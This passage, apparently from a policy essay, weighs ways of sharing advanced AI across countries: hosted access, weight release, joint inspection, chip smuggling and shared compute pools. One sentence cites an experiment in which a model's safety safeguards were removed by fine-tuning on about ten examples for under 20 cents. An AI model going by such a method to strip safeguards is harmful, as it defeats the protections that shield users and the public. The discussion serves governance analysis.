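Shared access carries the most direct risk, because every new user might misuse the system. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Handing over the weights would be irreversible. Offering the model as a hosted service would let its owner watch for abuse and cut off offenders, but the power to cut off users worried Indians after June. Governments could host the model in several countries under joint inspection, so that no single government could switch it off.

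Refusing access also creates a safety risk. Gomes argues that when governments restrict AI without offering an alternative, users turn to channels that nobody monitors. One network that American prosecutors broke up had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that restrictions can be evaded, but not that the buyers would have accepted inspectors in return for legal chips. Some probably would have, but a government that wanted chips for a secret weapons project would not.

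States can also begin sharing computing power without handing over any chips. India's government pays for access to a public pool of about 18,000 AI chips, sets the price and decides who may use it, according to Brookings. A similar international pool could serve universities and hospitals in countries with no chips, and its managers could record large training runs. The states that supply the chips could still withdraw them, so the pool would need a clause limiting when they may do so.
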